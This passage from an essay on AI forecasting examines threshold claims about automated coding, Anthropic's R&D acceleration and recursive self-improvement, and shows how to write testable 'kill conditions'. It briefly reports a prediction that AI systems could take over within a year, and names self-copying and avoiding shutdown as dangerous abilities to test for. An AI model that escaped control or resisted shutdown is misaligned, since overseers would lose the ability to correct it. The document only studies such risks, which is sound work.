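| 2 | 3.5 months | 20 | November 2027 |
| 4 | 5 months | 20 | September 2027 |
| 1.04 | 5 months | 20 | spring 2030 |

The alternative values all come from the AI Futures Project. The required uplift of 32 is the median in its full model, and the doubling time of 3.5 months is an adjusted figure from surveys of Anthropic's staff. The uplift of 4 is the average answer in one of those surveys, and 1.04 is about the lowest value that Kokotajlo thought possible.

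The new θ is an improvement. A twentyfold speed-up is clearly connected to replacing engineers, and raising the threshold to 32 delays the date by only four months. But the uncertainty has moved from the threshold to the driver, since nobody knows how large the uplift is today. METR used to measure it by randomly assigning tasks to be done with or without AI. METR (2026) reported in February that its latest data had become unreliable, mainly because more developers were refusing to take part if they might have to work without AI. AI probably helps these developers most, so the experiment understates the speed-up.

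Other measures need strong assumptions. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) inferred from this that AI had more than doubled researchers' output. The inference holds only if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with the modelling.

Staff surveys are easier to run, but reported uplift can cross a threshold when actual uplift has not. In October, users of Anthropic's best internal model reported being, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. Under the simple formula, an uplift of 12 grows to 20 in four months. If staff then reported an uplift of 20 while the company still needed its engineers, the group could blame either the survey or the threshold, unless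 it had said in advance which measure of uplift would count.

Accountants can measure revenue well, though it is only loosely connected with coding ability. Revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score from many benchmarks, but it also depends on prices, profit margins and how much computing power a company reserves for customers.

All three methods gave similar dates for the Automated Coder, which Kokotajlo found encouraging. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same few people chose the parameters for each method. They acknowledged that they might have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views, and that Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's results before setting his own parameters for the full one.

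### Ordinary learning or a moving threshold?

Kokotajlo had a good case for lowering θ in April. The required horizon was always a guess, and a system with a horizon of hours that does an impressive amount of a company's coding is evidence that the company won't need a horizon of several years. Lowering θ also exposed the forecast to an earlier test, unlike the debt analyst's move from 100% to 120%, which avoids one.

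The group has also been unusually open, publishing its old and new parameters with its reasons and letting readers enter their own values on its website. It has moved its dates both earlier and later, as we should expect from honest forecasters. If they could predict the direction of their next revision, they should have made it already.

However, Opus 4.6 affected both sides of the comparison. Its long horizon moved the driver closer to θ, and its impressiveness led Kokotajlo to lower θ. If it had scored well on METR's tasks but been disappointing in use, he could reasonably have raised θ to five years. Some value of θ will fit whatever the next system is like, so the data can improve the estimate of θ but can never refute the thesis that a required horizon exists.

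Scoring each new system against the θ that the group published before the system's release would allow both. If an AI system reaches the one-year horizon and its developer still depends on human engineers, that would count against the April threshold, even if the group has a better one by then. Anybody can do this scoring because the group keeps its old forecasts online.

The forecasts could also avoid refutation in a second way, which is harder to prevent. Since August, they have applied only if AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, and the November forecasts assume "no substantial deliberate slowdown". This is a legitimate auxiliary assumption, but companies are already discussing such a slowdown. Anthropic's chief executive called for a voluntary one, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using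 AI to speed up its own development?* If the companies slow down a little and the milestone doesn't arrive, the forecasters and their critics will disagree about whether the slowdown was "substantial". Defining the word now, with a limit on something like the growth of training compute, would prevent that argument.

### Grading *AI 2027*

The group has also graded its 2025 scenario by estimating how fast events are moving relative to it. In February 2026 it first put the pace at about two-thirds of the scenario's, and moved the likely arrival of AI that matches human experts to between 2029 and 2032, according to Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026). In August it raised the estimate to 70–90%, and calculated that at 75% the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027.

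A pace is a useful summary, but the group can't use it to test the scenario without naming a pace below which it would call the scenario wrong. Without that cutoff, events moving at 20% of the expected speed only make the scenario late, as events moving at 65% do. The measured pace also depends on which predictions are averaged. In August the group dropped some older ones, including its benchmark predictions for mid-2025. It kept its biggest miss, on how much the public cares about AI, but wondered whether it should have chosen a different measure. It also conceded that the scenario's forecast of a centralised Chinese AI effort by mid-2026 had apparently not come true.

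In November 2025, after Kokotajlo's dates had lengthened, *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, by Marcus, a critic of the AI 2027 forecast, treated the change as an admission that the forecast had never been sound. In 2026, the dates moved earlier again. The delay was evidence against the original date, but it didn't show that the scenario's mechanism was wrong.

Naam also compares the scenario with OpenAI's internal data. On *AI 2027*'s curve, AI systems should have managed tasks of about 11 hours at 80% success by July 2026. That is about 44 times as long as the tasks they managed in OpenAI's own research, where they did no better in July than over the first seven months of the year as a whole. Naam admits in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the two figures aren't directly comparable. The *AI 2027* forecasters had always expected a gap between benchmark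 tasks and real ones, but unless they say how large a gap they expected, neither figure can settle the scenario's grade.

### A model with no point of full automation

Kwa's alternative, from February 2026, has 8 parameters where the AI Futures Model has 33. It also drops the moment when AI can do everything. The share of AI research tasks that AI can do, f, rises towards 100% and never reaches it:

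f = 1 / (1 + (H/E)^v)

Here E is effective computing power, H is the value of E at which AI can do half the tasks, and v sets how quickly automation rises with E. People do the remaining tasks, and the automated ones take almost no time by comparison, so researchers work 1/(1 − f) times as fast. That makes them twice as fast at 50% automation, 10 times at 90%, 20 times at 95% and 100 times at 99%. Kwa's median date for 99% automation is late 2032.

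The formula for the speed-up doesn't contain a threshold, although a graph of it would seem to show one somewhere above 90%. Nothing special happens at the level H, even though it looks like a threshold.

The formula is also closely related to the uplift method. Substituting f into 1/(1 − f) gives 1 + (E/H)^v, so the uplift minus 1 grows exponentially whenever E does, which the AI Futures Project's simple method also assumes. Kwa's starting figures imply that E grows 13-fold a year, so the range for v gives a doubling time of 5 to 14 months for the uplift minus 1. Kokotajlo's five months is at the fast end. The four years between Kokotajlo's date and Kwa's therefore come largely from different growth rates, and only partly from different endpoints.

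The two models disagree about high uplifts. On Kwa's assumptions, an uplift of 20 means that people are still essential for one task in twenty. On Kokotajlo's, a company could do without human engineers once its coding uplift reaches about 20. A company that reached that uplift and still couldn't work without them would be evidence against the Automated Coder threshold. A company that ran its research with no human contribution would refute Kwa's assumption that f never reaches 100%, but Kwa presented the assumption as a deliberately conservative simplification. In principle, the doubling time can be used to test the dates, but Kwa notes that AI did too little AI research before 2025 to test the model on earlier years.

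### The November forecasts

On 5 November 2026, METR published new evidence from 11 weeks inside Anthropic. Its main finding was that Anthropic's scores on a capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the reason, and guessed that about 80% of the acceleration came from AI. Its overall estimate of the speed-up was a factor of about 2, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3.

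Readers can't check most of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. If the normal rate were 20% higher than the one METR used for comparison, the ratio would be 1.6 instead of 1.9.

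Five days later the AI Futures Project shortened its timelines sharply. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated from METR's figures that AI was making progress at Anthropic about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, which put events five months ahead of *AI 2027*. In August the group's estimate of the speed-up from AI had lagged further behind the scenario than its other measures. A closely related quantity had therefore gone from behind schedule to ahead of it in three months, probably more because it is hard to measure than because of what happened at Anthropic.

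All of them now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. This is roughly when a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Lifland's median forecast had been about 2030, and Kokotajlo had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

Kokotajlo's earlier forecast gave such an acceleration only about a 4% chance, according to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz in *Quickly, There's No Time*. The surprise counts against the August parameters as much as an equally improbable slowdown would have. This is easy to overlook because the surprise moved the forecast back towards the group's original date. If a faster model had given the acceleration a 40% chance, the likelihood ratio of the August parameters to that model would be 0.1.

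METR's central estimate is also hard to reconcile with Kwa's model. Experiments need computing power as well as people, so in that model research output grows as researchers' productivity raised to a power of at most 0.35. For AI to make progress 1.7 times as fast, it would have to make researchers at least about 4.5 times as productive. Kwa's highest figure for January was 2, which would reach about 4.6 by October at the fastest growth rate in the model's ranges. METR's central estimate therefore fits only if several parameters are at their extremes together, but the low end of METR's range fits easily.

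Anthropic's own threshold comes closer to being testable, because Anthropic set a number in advance and invited an outside group, METR, to check whether its models had reached it. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Anthropic had said it would take specific security and monitoring measures by the time AI sped up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. In August it said its models had not reached that point.

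The verdict was still unclear. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but called it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Cotra, who now works at METR, thought that the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in Anthropic's safety policy had been crossed, as Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. A range of 1.3 to 3 includes 2, so someone can still claim that Anthropic is below the line. Anthropic could have avoided this by stating whether the central estimate or one end of the range would determine if the line had been crossed.

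### When each gain pays for the next

The most consequential threshold in these forecasts concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Like the epidemic claim, it is about feedback, with R replaced by k, the number of further units of improvement that each unit of improvement in AI helps researchers make. When k is below 1, the same formula, 1/(1 − k), gives the total gain, and when k is above 1, each gain leads to a larger one.

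In September Naam estimated that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. That implies a k between 0.1 and 0.2, so feedback adds 11% to 25% to progress from other causes. If AI now makes progress 1.7 times as fast, k is about 0.4, which is well above Naam's range and well below the threshold of 1. A k of 0.5 would double the pace of progress and keep it there indefinitely, so a doubling doesn't show that the loop has crossed the threshold or that it will.

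The argument is mostly about how k will change. It should rise as AI takes over more of the research, because people will slow the loop less, but fall as researchers use up the easier discoveries. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* weighs these effects by comparing how fast AI software has improved with how fast the number of researchers has grown, and finds that software has probably improved faster. If that continued once AI supplied all the research effort, each doubling of the software would lead to more than one further doubling.

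Naam expects diminishing returns to dominate even then. One reason is that large numbers of AI systems working in parallel solve many problems faster but gain little on harder ones, as Naam's *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* argues from the few experiments available. Estimating historical returns by counting researchers also leaves out the computing power their experiments used. If computing power grew faster than the number of researchers, those returns are lower than they seem.

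Passing the threshold wouldn't determine how fast growth is afterwards. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that growth can only approach infinity at a definite date if the time each trip around the loop takes rapidly approaches zero. Suppose each trip multiplies the gain by 1.5. If every trip takes six months, the gains grow 2.25-fold a year but never become infinite. If the trips take six months, then three, then one and a half, and so on, infinitely many fit into a year. Anyone who forecasts an "intelligence explosion" should say which kind of growth they expect, since an observation that refutes one can be compatible with the other.

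Forecasts made in late 2026 differ widely. NDTV's *AI Could Start Improving Itself By 2027* (2026) reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, moved his most likely date for full self-improvement from 2028 to 2027. Clark relied partly on a test of research judgement, in which Anthropic's Opus 5.5 beat a baseline set by 24 human experts at about a thirtieth of their cost per attempt. The test covered designing experiments and reading the results, but not choosing the problem. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano predicted very rapid progress soon, and said that AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months. Mowshowitz gave a little under a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, and said it would be surprising not to see something close to one by the end of 2028 if nobody slows development down.

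Naam deserves credit for writing "I could be wrong" and promising to update as the data change, but the promise doesn't specify which figure would make Naam give up the estimate.

Repeating METR's assessment would provide useful data. Suppose that in October 2027 Anthropic's pace would still be twice the old rate under a weak loop, and four times the old rate under a loop near the threshold. If METR's range of 1.3 to 3 is treated as a 95% interval, and the next estimate is equally uncertain, using a cut-off of 2.8 would lead to the wrong conclusion only about 5% of the time. A single repeat could therefore distinguish a pace of 2 from a pace of 4, but not from a pace of 2.5.

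The repeat would also have to settle how much of the acceleration comes from AI. According to Naam, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it. Naam also says that part of Anthropic's rise in public results came from catching up with its competitors. Epoch AI found faster progress across the industry on three of four measures, but the best description was one trend for models trained to reason step by step and a slower one for the rest. If the bend in Anthropic's curve came from a change in the kind of model, we can't infer from it how strong the loop is. And if METR chose October 2025 as the turning point because the curve bends there, the interval of 1.5 to 2.8 is too narrow, because a search for a threshold always finds one. Companies could help by publishing their staff numbers and spending on experiments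 alongside the scores.

OpenAI's month-by-month data on ordinary research work would test the claim more directly. Self-improvement without people requires long chains of research tasks, so the 80% horizon on real work would have to rise from minutes to weeks. Anthropic reported that AI collaborated on or led more than 90% of its research tasks, but reported none that AI completed autonomously. If the number of autonomously completed tasks is still zero when the Superhuman AI Researcher is due, the forecast has failed, and if it climbs quickly during 2027, Naam's estimate becomes doubtful.

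The time between generations is also measurable. METR lists three unreleased Anthropic models whose training ended in July, in August or September, and in September or October 2026. Three dates are too few to show whether the interval is shrinking, and the models may differ greatly in size. With a longer series that included the capability gained at each step, forecasters could estimate both k and how long each loop takes.

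## How is a kill condition written, step by step?

A typical threshold claim is "AI will transform research once it is reliable enough." Reliability is the driver and transformed research is the outcome, but the claim has no threshold value θ, no measure and no date, so no result could contradict it.

Suppose the director of a medical charity makes this claim and wants to plan staffing around it. The charity pays 40 teams to write systematic reviews, which collect every trial of a treatment and combine the results. Its head of methods doubts that any threshold exists, and the two agree to write down what would settle the matter. All the figures in this example are invented.

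### From a slogan to a signed text

They first choose between the crossing, response and feedback readings. When asked for a reason, the director says staff have to check everything the AI system produces until its mistakes are rare enough, and will then stop. This describes a response, and one closer to a step than a kink.

> Research teams will save little time until AI passes a critical level of reliability, and soon after that they will save a great deal.

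Next they need separate measures of the driver and the outcome, and "research" is too broad for either. They choose data extraction, the stage of a review when someone copies figures such as the number of patients and the dose from each trial report. The driver is the share of reports from which the AI system copies every figure correctly, scored against 1,000 reports that two people have already extracted by hand. The outcome is the median staff time per report in the teams' timesheets, which is now 60 minutes, nearly all of it spent checking the system's work. Measuring reliability by how many reports the teams leave unchecked would be circular, because that number would rise whenever staff time fell, whatever the system's accuracy.

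> Staff time per report will stay near 60 minutes until the AI system copies every figure correctly from a critical share of reports. Soon after that, staff time will fall sharply.

The director gives up a lot by making a claim about data extraction, because it can succeed or fail whether or not AI transforms laboratory work.

The value of θ comes from the charity's accounts. An hour of checking costs £40, and an error that nobody catches costs £2,000 on average, mostly in reanalysis and published corrections. By the same arithmetic as for the pharmacy's prescriptions, checking costs more than it saves when fewer than 2% of reports contain an error. Anyone can dispute these costs before seeing what the teams do.

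> The critical share is 98%, because checking a report costs £40 and a missed error costs £2,000.

With θ at 98%, the size of the test starts to matter. On a test of 100 reports, a system whose true share is 97% would score 98% or more 42% of the time. With 1,000 reports, it would do so about 3% of the time.

The head of methods offers the rival forecast that staff will check less carefully as errors become rarer, cutting their time per report by another 15% each time the share of faulty reports halves. The AI system now makes a mistake in 10% of reports, so the rival forecast is 41 minutes per report when that share reaches 2%. The director expects 10 minutes per report, because teams would spot-check one report in ten, which takes an average of 6 minutes per report, and need another 4 minutes to run the system.

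> At a score of 98%, the thesis predicts about 10 minutes of staff time per report. The rival predicts about 41.

They then set the longest delay. A review takes about a year and teams don't change their methods halfway through, so the director asks for 18 months. The head of methods agrees but also wants an end date, in case the system never reaches 98%.

> The fall will be complete 18 months after the first quarterly score of 98% or more. If there is no such score by the end of 2029, this text lapses without a verdict.

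The cut-off goes about halfway between the two predictions. A second trigger covers the opposite surprise, in which teams save the time long before the system is good enough.

> The thesis fails if median staff time is above 25 minutes in the quarter that begins 18 months after the first score of 98% or more. It also fails if the median is 25 minutes or less in any quarter when the score is below 96%.

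The longest argument is about the auxiliary assumptions. The director proposes giving no verdict unless at least 30 teams have used the system throughout the 18 months. The head of methods objects that teams might refuse to use a reliable system, which would be evidence against the thesis, so they change "used" to "had access to". They also worry that journals may insist on human checks, and that the test reports may be in the system's training data.

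> There is no verdict if fewer than 30 teams had access to the system for the full 18 months, if the main journals require a person to check every report, or if the system's developer trained it on the test reports.

Every exception weakens the claim. If the three assumptions are independent and have a 95%, 90% and 95% chance of holding, there is an 81% chance that all of them hold. The charity therefore has a nearly one in five chance of waiting for years and learning nothing.

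The judge should be somebody who gains nothing from either verdict and who gets the data directly.

> A statistician at a university that the charity does not fund will receive the scores and timesheets and publish a verdict within 30 days. If the thesis fails, the director will withdraw the 98% figure and the staffing plan based on it.

Before they sign, they give the statistician some made-up timesheets and ask for a verdict. This takes an afternoon and shows whether a stranger reads the text the same way they do. Then they date the text and put a copy in a public archive.

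> Version 1, signed on 11 January 2027 by the director and the head of methods.

The signed document consists of the indented passages from the second one onwards.

### Checking the draft for circularity

To check whether the text is circular, they list results that could plausibly happen and ask the statistician for a verdict on each.

| AI system's score | Median staff time | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
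| 98% in mid-2028 | 9 minutes, 18 months later | thesis survives |
| 98% in mid-2028 | 24 minutes, 18 months later | thesis survives, on weak evidence |
| 98% in mid-2028 | 38 minutes, 18 months later | thesis fails |
| 93% in mid-2028 | already 20 minutes | thesis fails |
| 97% at most by the end of 2029 | 45 minutes | no verdict |
| 98% in mid-2028, but journals require checks | 50 minutes | no verdict |

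Two of the six results would refute the thesis, and the head of methods thinks a result of about 38 minutes is the most likely. Under the director's original sentence, each of the six would count as a success, a partial success or a sign that AI wasn't reliable enough yet.

The row that ends at 97% leaves the thesis untested, because the director said what would happen "once" a system reaches 98%, not that one would get there by 2029. If the staffing plan depends on a date, the director should add one, and that row would then refute the date.

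### A threshold that nobody can measure

A draft can pass this check and still be useless. Suppose an adviser to AI companies chooses METR's time horizon as the driver and writes: "The thesis fails if AI reaches a 50% time horizon of one work-year, and the company that built it still needs as many researchers 18 months later." The outcome is separate from the driver, and a plausible result would refute the claim. But the longest tasks in the set that Nguyen and Fithian analysed take about 30 hours, while a work-year is about 2,000 hours, six doublings longer. With a task set like that, nobody could tell when AI had reached the threshold.

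METR's curve can still produce a figure, but a nearly meaningless one. Suppose a system's 80% horizon is a fifth of its 50% horizon. By METR's formula, a system with a 50% horizon of one work-year would succeed on about 97% of 30-hour tasks, and a system with half that horizon on about 95%. On 20 such tasks, the first would be expected to fail 0.5 times and the second 0.9 times, so one failure could easily come from either. Running each task several times doesn't help much, because a system's attempts at the same task usually all succeed or all fail.

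METR extended the range in November 2026 by adding much longer tasks. But one attempt at each of 50 tasks that take a person a year would require 50 years of skilled work, and the results would arrive at least a year after the start. The adviser could reduce θ to 20 hours to get a test at once, but that would test a different claim, since θ was set at a work-year because research projects take about that long.

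### Drafting for somebody else

Forecasting platforms' rules for settling questions also cover awkward cases. Metaculus adds fine print to its questions and can annul a question that events have made impossible to answer. The charity's "no verdict" clause serves the same purpose. The platforms' rules are useful to copy because their writers have had to deal with sources that stop publishing and events that happen an hour after the deadline.

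Most people who make threshold claims haven't written anything like this, but an outsider can do it for them. Ryan Greenblatt did so in late 2025, in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* Anthropic had told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, with abilities that match or exceed those of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. That is hard to test directly, so Greenblatt listed what such a system could automate. It could carry on AI research without human help, at least about as fast as people do. It could also do nearly all the remote research work of any given company in most scientific fields, and the vast majority of office jobs that people can do remotely.

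Greenblatt proposed that the prediction would be clearly false if AI systems obviously couldn't do any of these by the start of July 2027. This deadline is generous, since Greenblatt thought "early 2027" more naturally meant the first four months of the year. According to the text, employees of AI companies should be able to tell quite easily whether AI had automated AI research, while outsiders might have to wait if a company kept its best system private.

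Under this wording, the prediction would not be "clearly" false if AI could do only one of the three things by July 2027, even though Anthropic's description covers all three. Anthropic also never agreed to the text, and Greenblatt could only invite it to correct mistakes.

Anthropic's probability was unclear as well, because it wrote "we expect" in one place and "could emerge" in another. Greenblatt assumed about 50% and gave the event 6%. With those figures a miss has a likelihood ratio of 0.5/0.94, or 0.53, which is weak evidence against Anthropic's view of AI progress. Success would have a ratio of more than 8. Greenblatt therefore looked for earlier tests, and worked backwards from powerful AI in March 2027 by squeezing the *AI 2027* scenario into 60% of its original length. The result was a series of checkpoints for research engineers inside an AI company:

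| Date | Speed-up of engineers | Tasks that AI usually completes |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 1.8 times | a day of an engineer's work |
| June 2026 | almost 3 times | two weeks |
| September 2026 | about 5 times | many months |
| December 2026 | full automation | nearly all |

Greenblatt expected progress to be three or four times slower, so that December 2026 would look like the row for March.

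The speed-up column has been hard to use because estimates for the second half of 2026 ranged from 2 to 12, so whether the September checkpoint was missed or passed depends on which estimate is used. Redwood Research had warned that speed-ups might be tricky to judge. The task column is clearer. Greenblatt's September checkpoint also required AI to complete 90% of tasks that take a few weeks, whereas the 80% horizon in OpenAI's internal data was measured in minutes. OpenAI is a different company, but the gap is enormous.

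Greenblatt's own expectations are out of date too. They were based on a trend that put the 80% horizon on METR's tasks at 3 hours by the end of 2026, but Claude Mythos Preview had reached about 4 hours early that year. The essay had already set out how Greenblatt's forecast would change in each case. For example, if engineers were working three times as fast in June and AI usually completed multi-week tasks, Greenblatt would raise the 6% forecast to about 15%.

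### What would flip a verdict

*Situational Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard* (2026) grades eight predictions from Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, which called artificial general intelligence by 2027 "strikingly plausible". It rates three on track, one wrong, two open and two too early to grade. Its most valuable part applies the idea of a kill condition by listing what would change four of the verdicts.

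Some of these conditions are good. The prediction that AI will outdo college graduates is wrong if, at the end of 2026, leading models can't finish most representative entry-level office tasks without a person fixing their work. The prediction about effective computing power is wrong if the next generation of models falls more than a factor of ten below the trend. An earlier audit found that individual models were scattered by about a factor of three on either side of the trend, so ordinary scatter is unlikely to trigger this condition.

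The condition for the most important prediction, AGI by 2027, is unfinished. The prediction will count as wrong if no system has demonstrably automated "a meaningful fraction" of AI research engineering by 1 January 2028. The scorecard includes a promise to define "meaningful" before the deadline and a request for readers' suggestions. The definition will probably decide the verdict. By Anthropic's figures, a definition that counts collaboration would make the prediction true today, and one that counts only autonomous work might make it false in 2028. The longer the choice is delayed, the harder it will be to make without knowing which verdict each definition would give.

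The scorecard also sensibly grades vague predictions by what a careful reader in 2024 would have understood, not by the reading that is easiest to defend now. This mattered for its one verdict of "wrong", on the claim that open-source AI would fade. The author put open models three to six months behind the best proprietary ones. A commenter replied that open models were much further behind and that the proprietary lead still held. The author conceded that "open source will fade" and "secrecy gives a lasting advantage" are different claims, and that the second might still be unresolved.

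The author grades the predictions personally. The author also discloses an interest in the website that hosts the results and says much of the text was written with AI. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, also grades its own predictions. It has published 78 since 2018 and graded 69 of them, with a written justification for each grade. Self-grading is weaker than grading by an outside judge, but publishing the reasons lets others dispute the grades.

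### Looking for a question that both sides accept

The director and the head of methods found a test quickly because their disagreement was narrow. On larger questions, the search can take months. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a 2023 attempt with 22 participants. Half were concerned that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. The other half were sceptics, mostly forecasters with outstanding records. Over eight weeks they read, argued and looked for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds as much as possible. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the typical concerned participant spent 31.

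One of the best questions they found was whether METR or a similar group would discover that AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Learning the answer should narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents' probabilities from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%. The discussion changed forecasts little. The sceptics' median went from 0.10% to 0.12%. The concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%, but half of those who lowered their estimates attributed the change to new attention to AI risk from politicians and the public.

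*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, calls a question a convergent crux if two people expect to disagree less once they know the answer. An example shows why such questions are scarce. Suppose that Ann gives a catastrophe 25% and Bob gives it 1%, and that both think a certain test result has a 20% chance. The result would move Ann to 6% and Bob to 3%, leaving a gap of 3 points. Its absence would move Ann to 29.75% and Bob to 0.5%, leaving a gap of 29.25. Weighted by the chance of each outcome, the gap averages 24 points, the same as now. The average gap can't shrink if two people agree on how likely a result is. So opponents who want a useful test should first look for events in the next few years to which they assign different probabilities. The institute's participants often disagreed little about the next few years, since much of their dispute was about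 the decades after 2030.

The participants also found it very informative to know whether their peers would change their minds by 2030. That would make a poor kill condition, because nobody would change their mind if everybody waited for others to do so first.

Even a well-designed joint test may not change either side's beliefs. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a study of scholars who had run joint research with their opponents, found that about 34% reported changing their beliefs, 24% reported no change, and 41% gave answers too complicated to classify as either.

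### Do limits set in advance change behaviour?

Psychologists call the habit of continuing to invest in a failing plan escalation of commitment. In *Effects of causal loop diagrams on escalating commitment*, Pala, Vriens and Vennix asked students to back a supermarket's new strategy with up to €1 million. One group put in an average of €774,000. After learning that the strategy was doing badly, it still put in €624,000.

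Simonson and Staw (1992), in *Deescalation Strategies*, tested six ways of reducing this tendency on people who had received bad news about an earlier investment, and measured how much more money they then committed. One of the three most effective was to have people write down minimum targets and agree that missing them would lead to a change of policy. The other two were making failure less threatening and telling people that they would be judged on how they made the decision. Telling people that they would be judged on how their first investment turned out had the opposite effect, and carefully listing pros and cons did not help.

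This is the closest experimental support for kill conditions, and it also suggests how to treat someone whose thesis fails. If a failed condition damages the claimant's reputation, they have more reason to dispute the verdict, so the charity would do better to praise the director for setting a clear test.

In a later experiment, however, Boulding, Morgan and Staelin (1997), in *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain*, asked senior executives whether to stop a failing new product. Committing in advance to a rule they had written themselves did little to reduce their bias towards carrying on. Committing to a rule set for them, or bringing in somebody new to make the decision, did reduce it. According to Pala and colleagues, the managers distorted the information they received to justify carrying on.

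A limit can even encourage people to continue. In *The goal is attainable*, Liang (2021) gave 128 business students a case about a new car valve. Some were told that its market share had to be at least 25%, and all the students learned that the share had slipped from 25.25% to 23.75%. The rule meant the product should be stopped, but the students who had the rule rated the result as less bad than the other students did and were more likely to continue. Liang attributes this to the students treating the limit as a goal they had almost reached.

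This evidence supports letting the rival help set the cut-off and an outsider apply it, especially when the result falls just on the wrong side. The charity's director may well see a median of 27 minutes as nearly 25. But these experiments all measured spending in a single session, and a forecaster who must abandon a belief after three years may behave differently.

### What a condition can cost

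The measure may not track the change that the forecast is about. In 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it within twelve. Redwood Research argues that the share of code is a poor guide to progress. Anthropic's staff said that AI made them only 20% to 40% faster at a time when it was probably writing most of the code they committed. A condition based on the share of code could therefore have been met while research hardly changed. The charity's measure has a similar weakness, because staff time would also fall if teams became careless. The statistician could guard against this by re-checking a sample of the finished reviews.

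A kill condition can also be met when the thesis is true, and each "or" makes this more likely. If a text lists four independent conditions and each has a 5% chance of being met when the thesis is true, there is a 19% chance that at least one will be. Under the *Situational Awareness* scorecard, the scaling prediction would count as wrong if a major laboratory publicly abandoned the idea that larger models keep getting better. A company might do that because it had run out of money, which would be no evidence about whether larger models keep getting better.

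The opposite problem, a condition that will never be met, is harder to notice. A claimant who cares about looking right has an incentive to write one, such as "I will give up this thesis if AI is no better at research in 2050 than it is today." That condition has a measure and a date, and a fair chance of finding a judge. The rival can expose the problem by publishing the probability that the condition will be met if the rival view is correct. The head of methods puts that probability at 85% for the charity's condition, but almost anybody would put it close to zero for the 2050 one.

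Critics who draft a kill condition may be tempted to set a standard that the claimant never meant. Greenblatt reduced this risk by choosing the later meaning of "early 2027" and quoting the passages each requirement was based on.

### Changing the text, and having no test yet

Honest claimants will sometimes want to revise a signed condition. Suppose that in March 2028 the charity's insurer doubles its estimate of what a missed error costs. The arithmetic behind θ then gives 99%, not 98%. The director can record the change like this:

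> Version 2 (3 March 2028) changes the critical share from 98% to 99% because the insurer now puts the cost of a missed error at £4,000. We made this change knowing that the AI system scored 97% in January and that median staff time was 55 minutes. The statistician will still judge version 1 on its original terms.

The line about what was known matters most. It shows that no one had yet observed a score of 98%, so the change can't have been a response to a miss. If the entry had been made in 2030, after a median of 38 minutes, it would be a new thesis written after the first had failed. Because version 1 stays in force, the director also can't escape a verdict by revising often. If a prediction does fail, it is worth adding a short explanation of why. The State of AI Report publishes such post-mortems, and one common mistake it found was picking the right trend but the wrong company.

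Some claims cannot be tested yet, like the adviser's threshold of one work-year. The adviser can say so in writing and name what is missing: "Nobody can test this until a task set includes at least 20 tasks that take people 1,000 hours or more. I will look again in January 2028." Without a date, the adviser could keep saying "not yet" indefinitely. In the meantime, the adviser can test a related claim about shorter projects, such as that companies needed fewer engineers for week-long projects once AI could complete them. If that claim failed, it would not refute the claim about a work-year, but it would make the reasoning behind it less credible.

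Another substitute is the forecaster's record on nearer questions. Many of the questions from the Forecasting Research Institute's earlier tournament will settle by 2030. In its review of the results so far, the institute hopes to learn from these questions whether people who forecast well over five to eight years hold different views about the long run. That would give us some evidence about whom to trust on a threshold decades away, but it wouldn't show whether the threshold exists.
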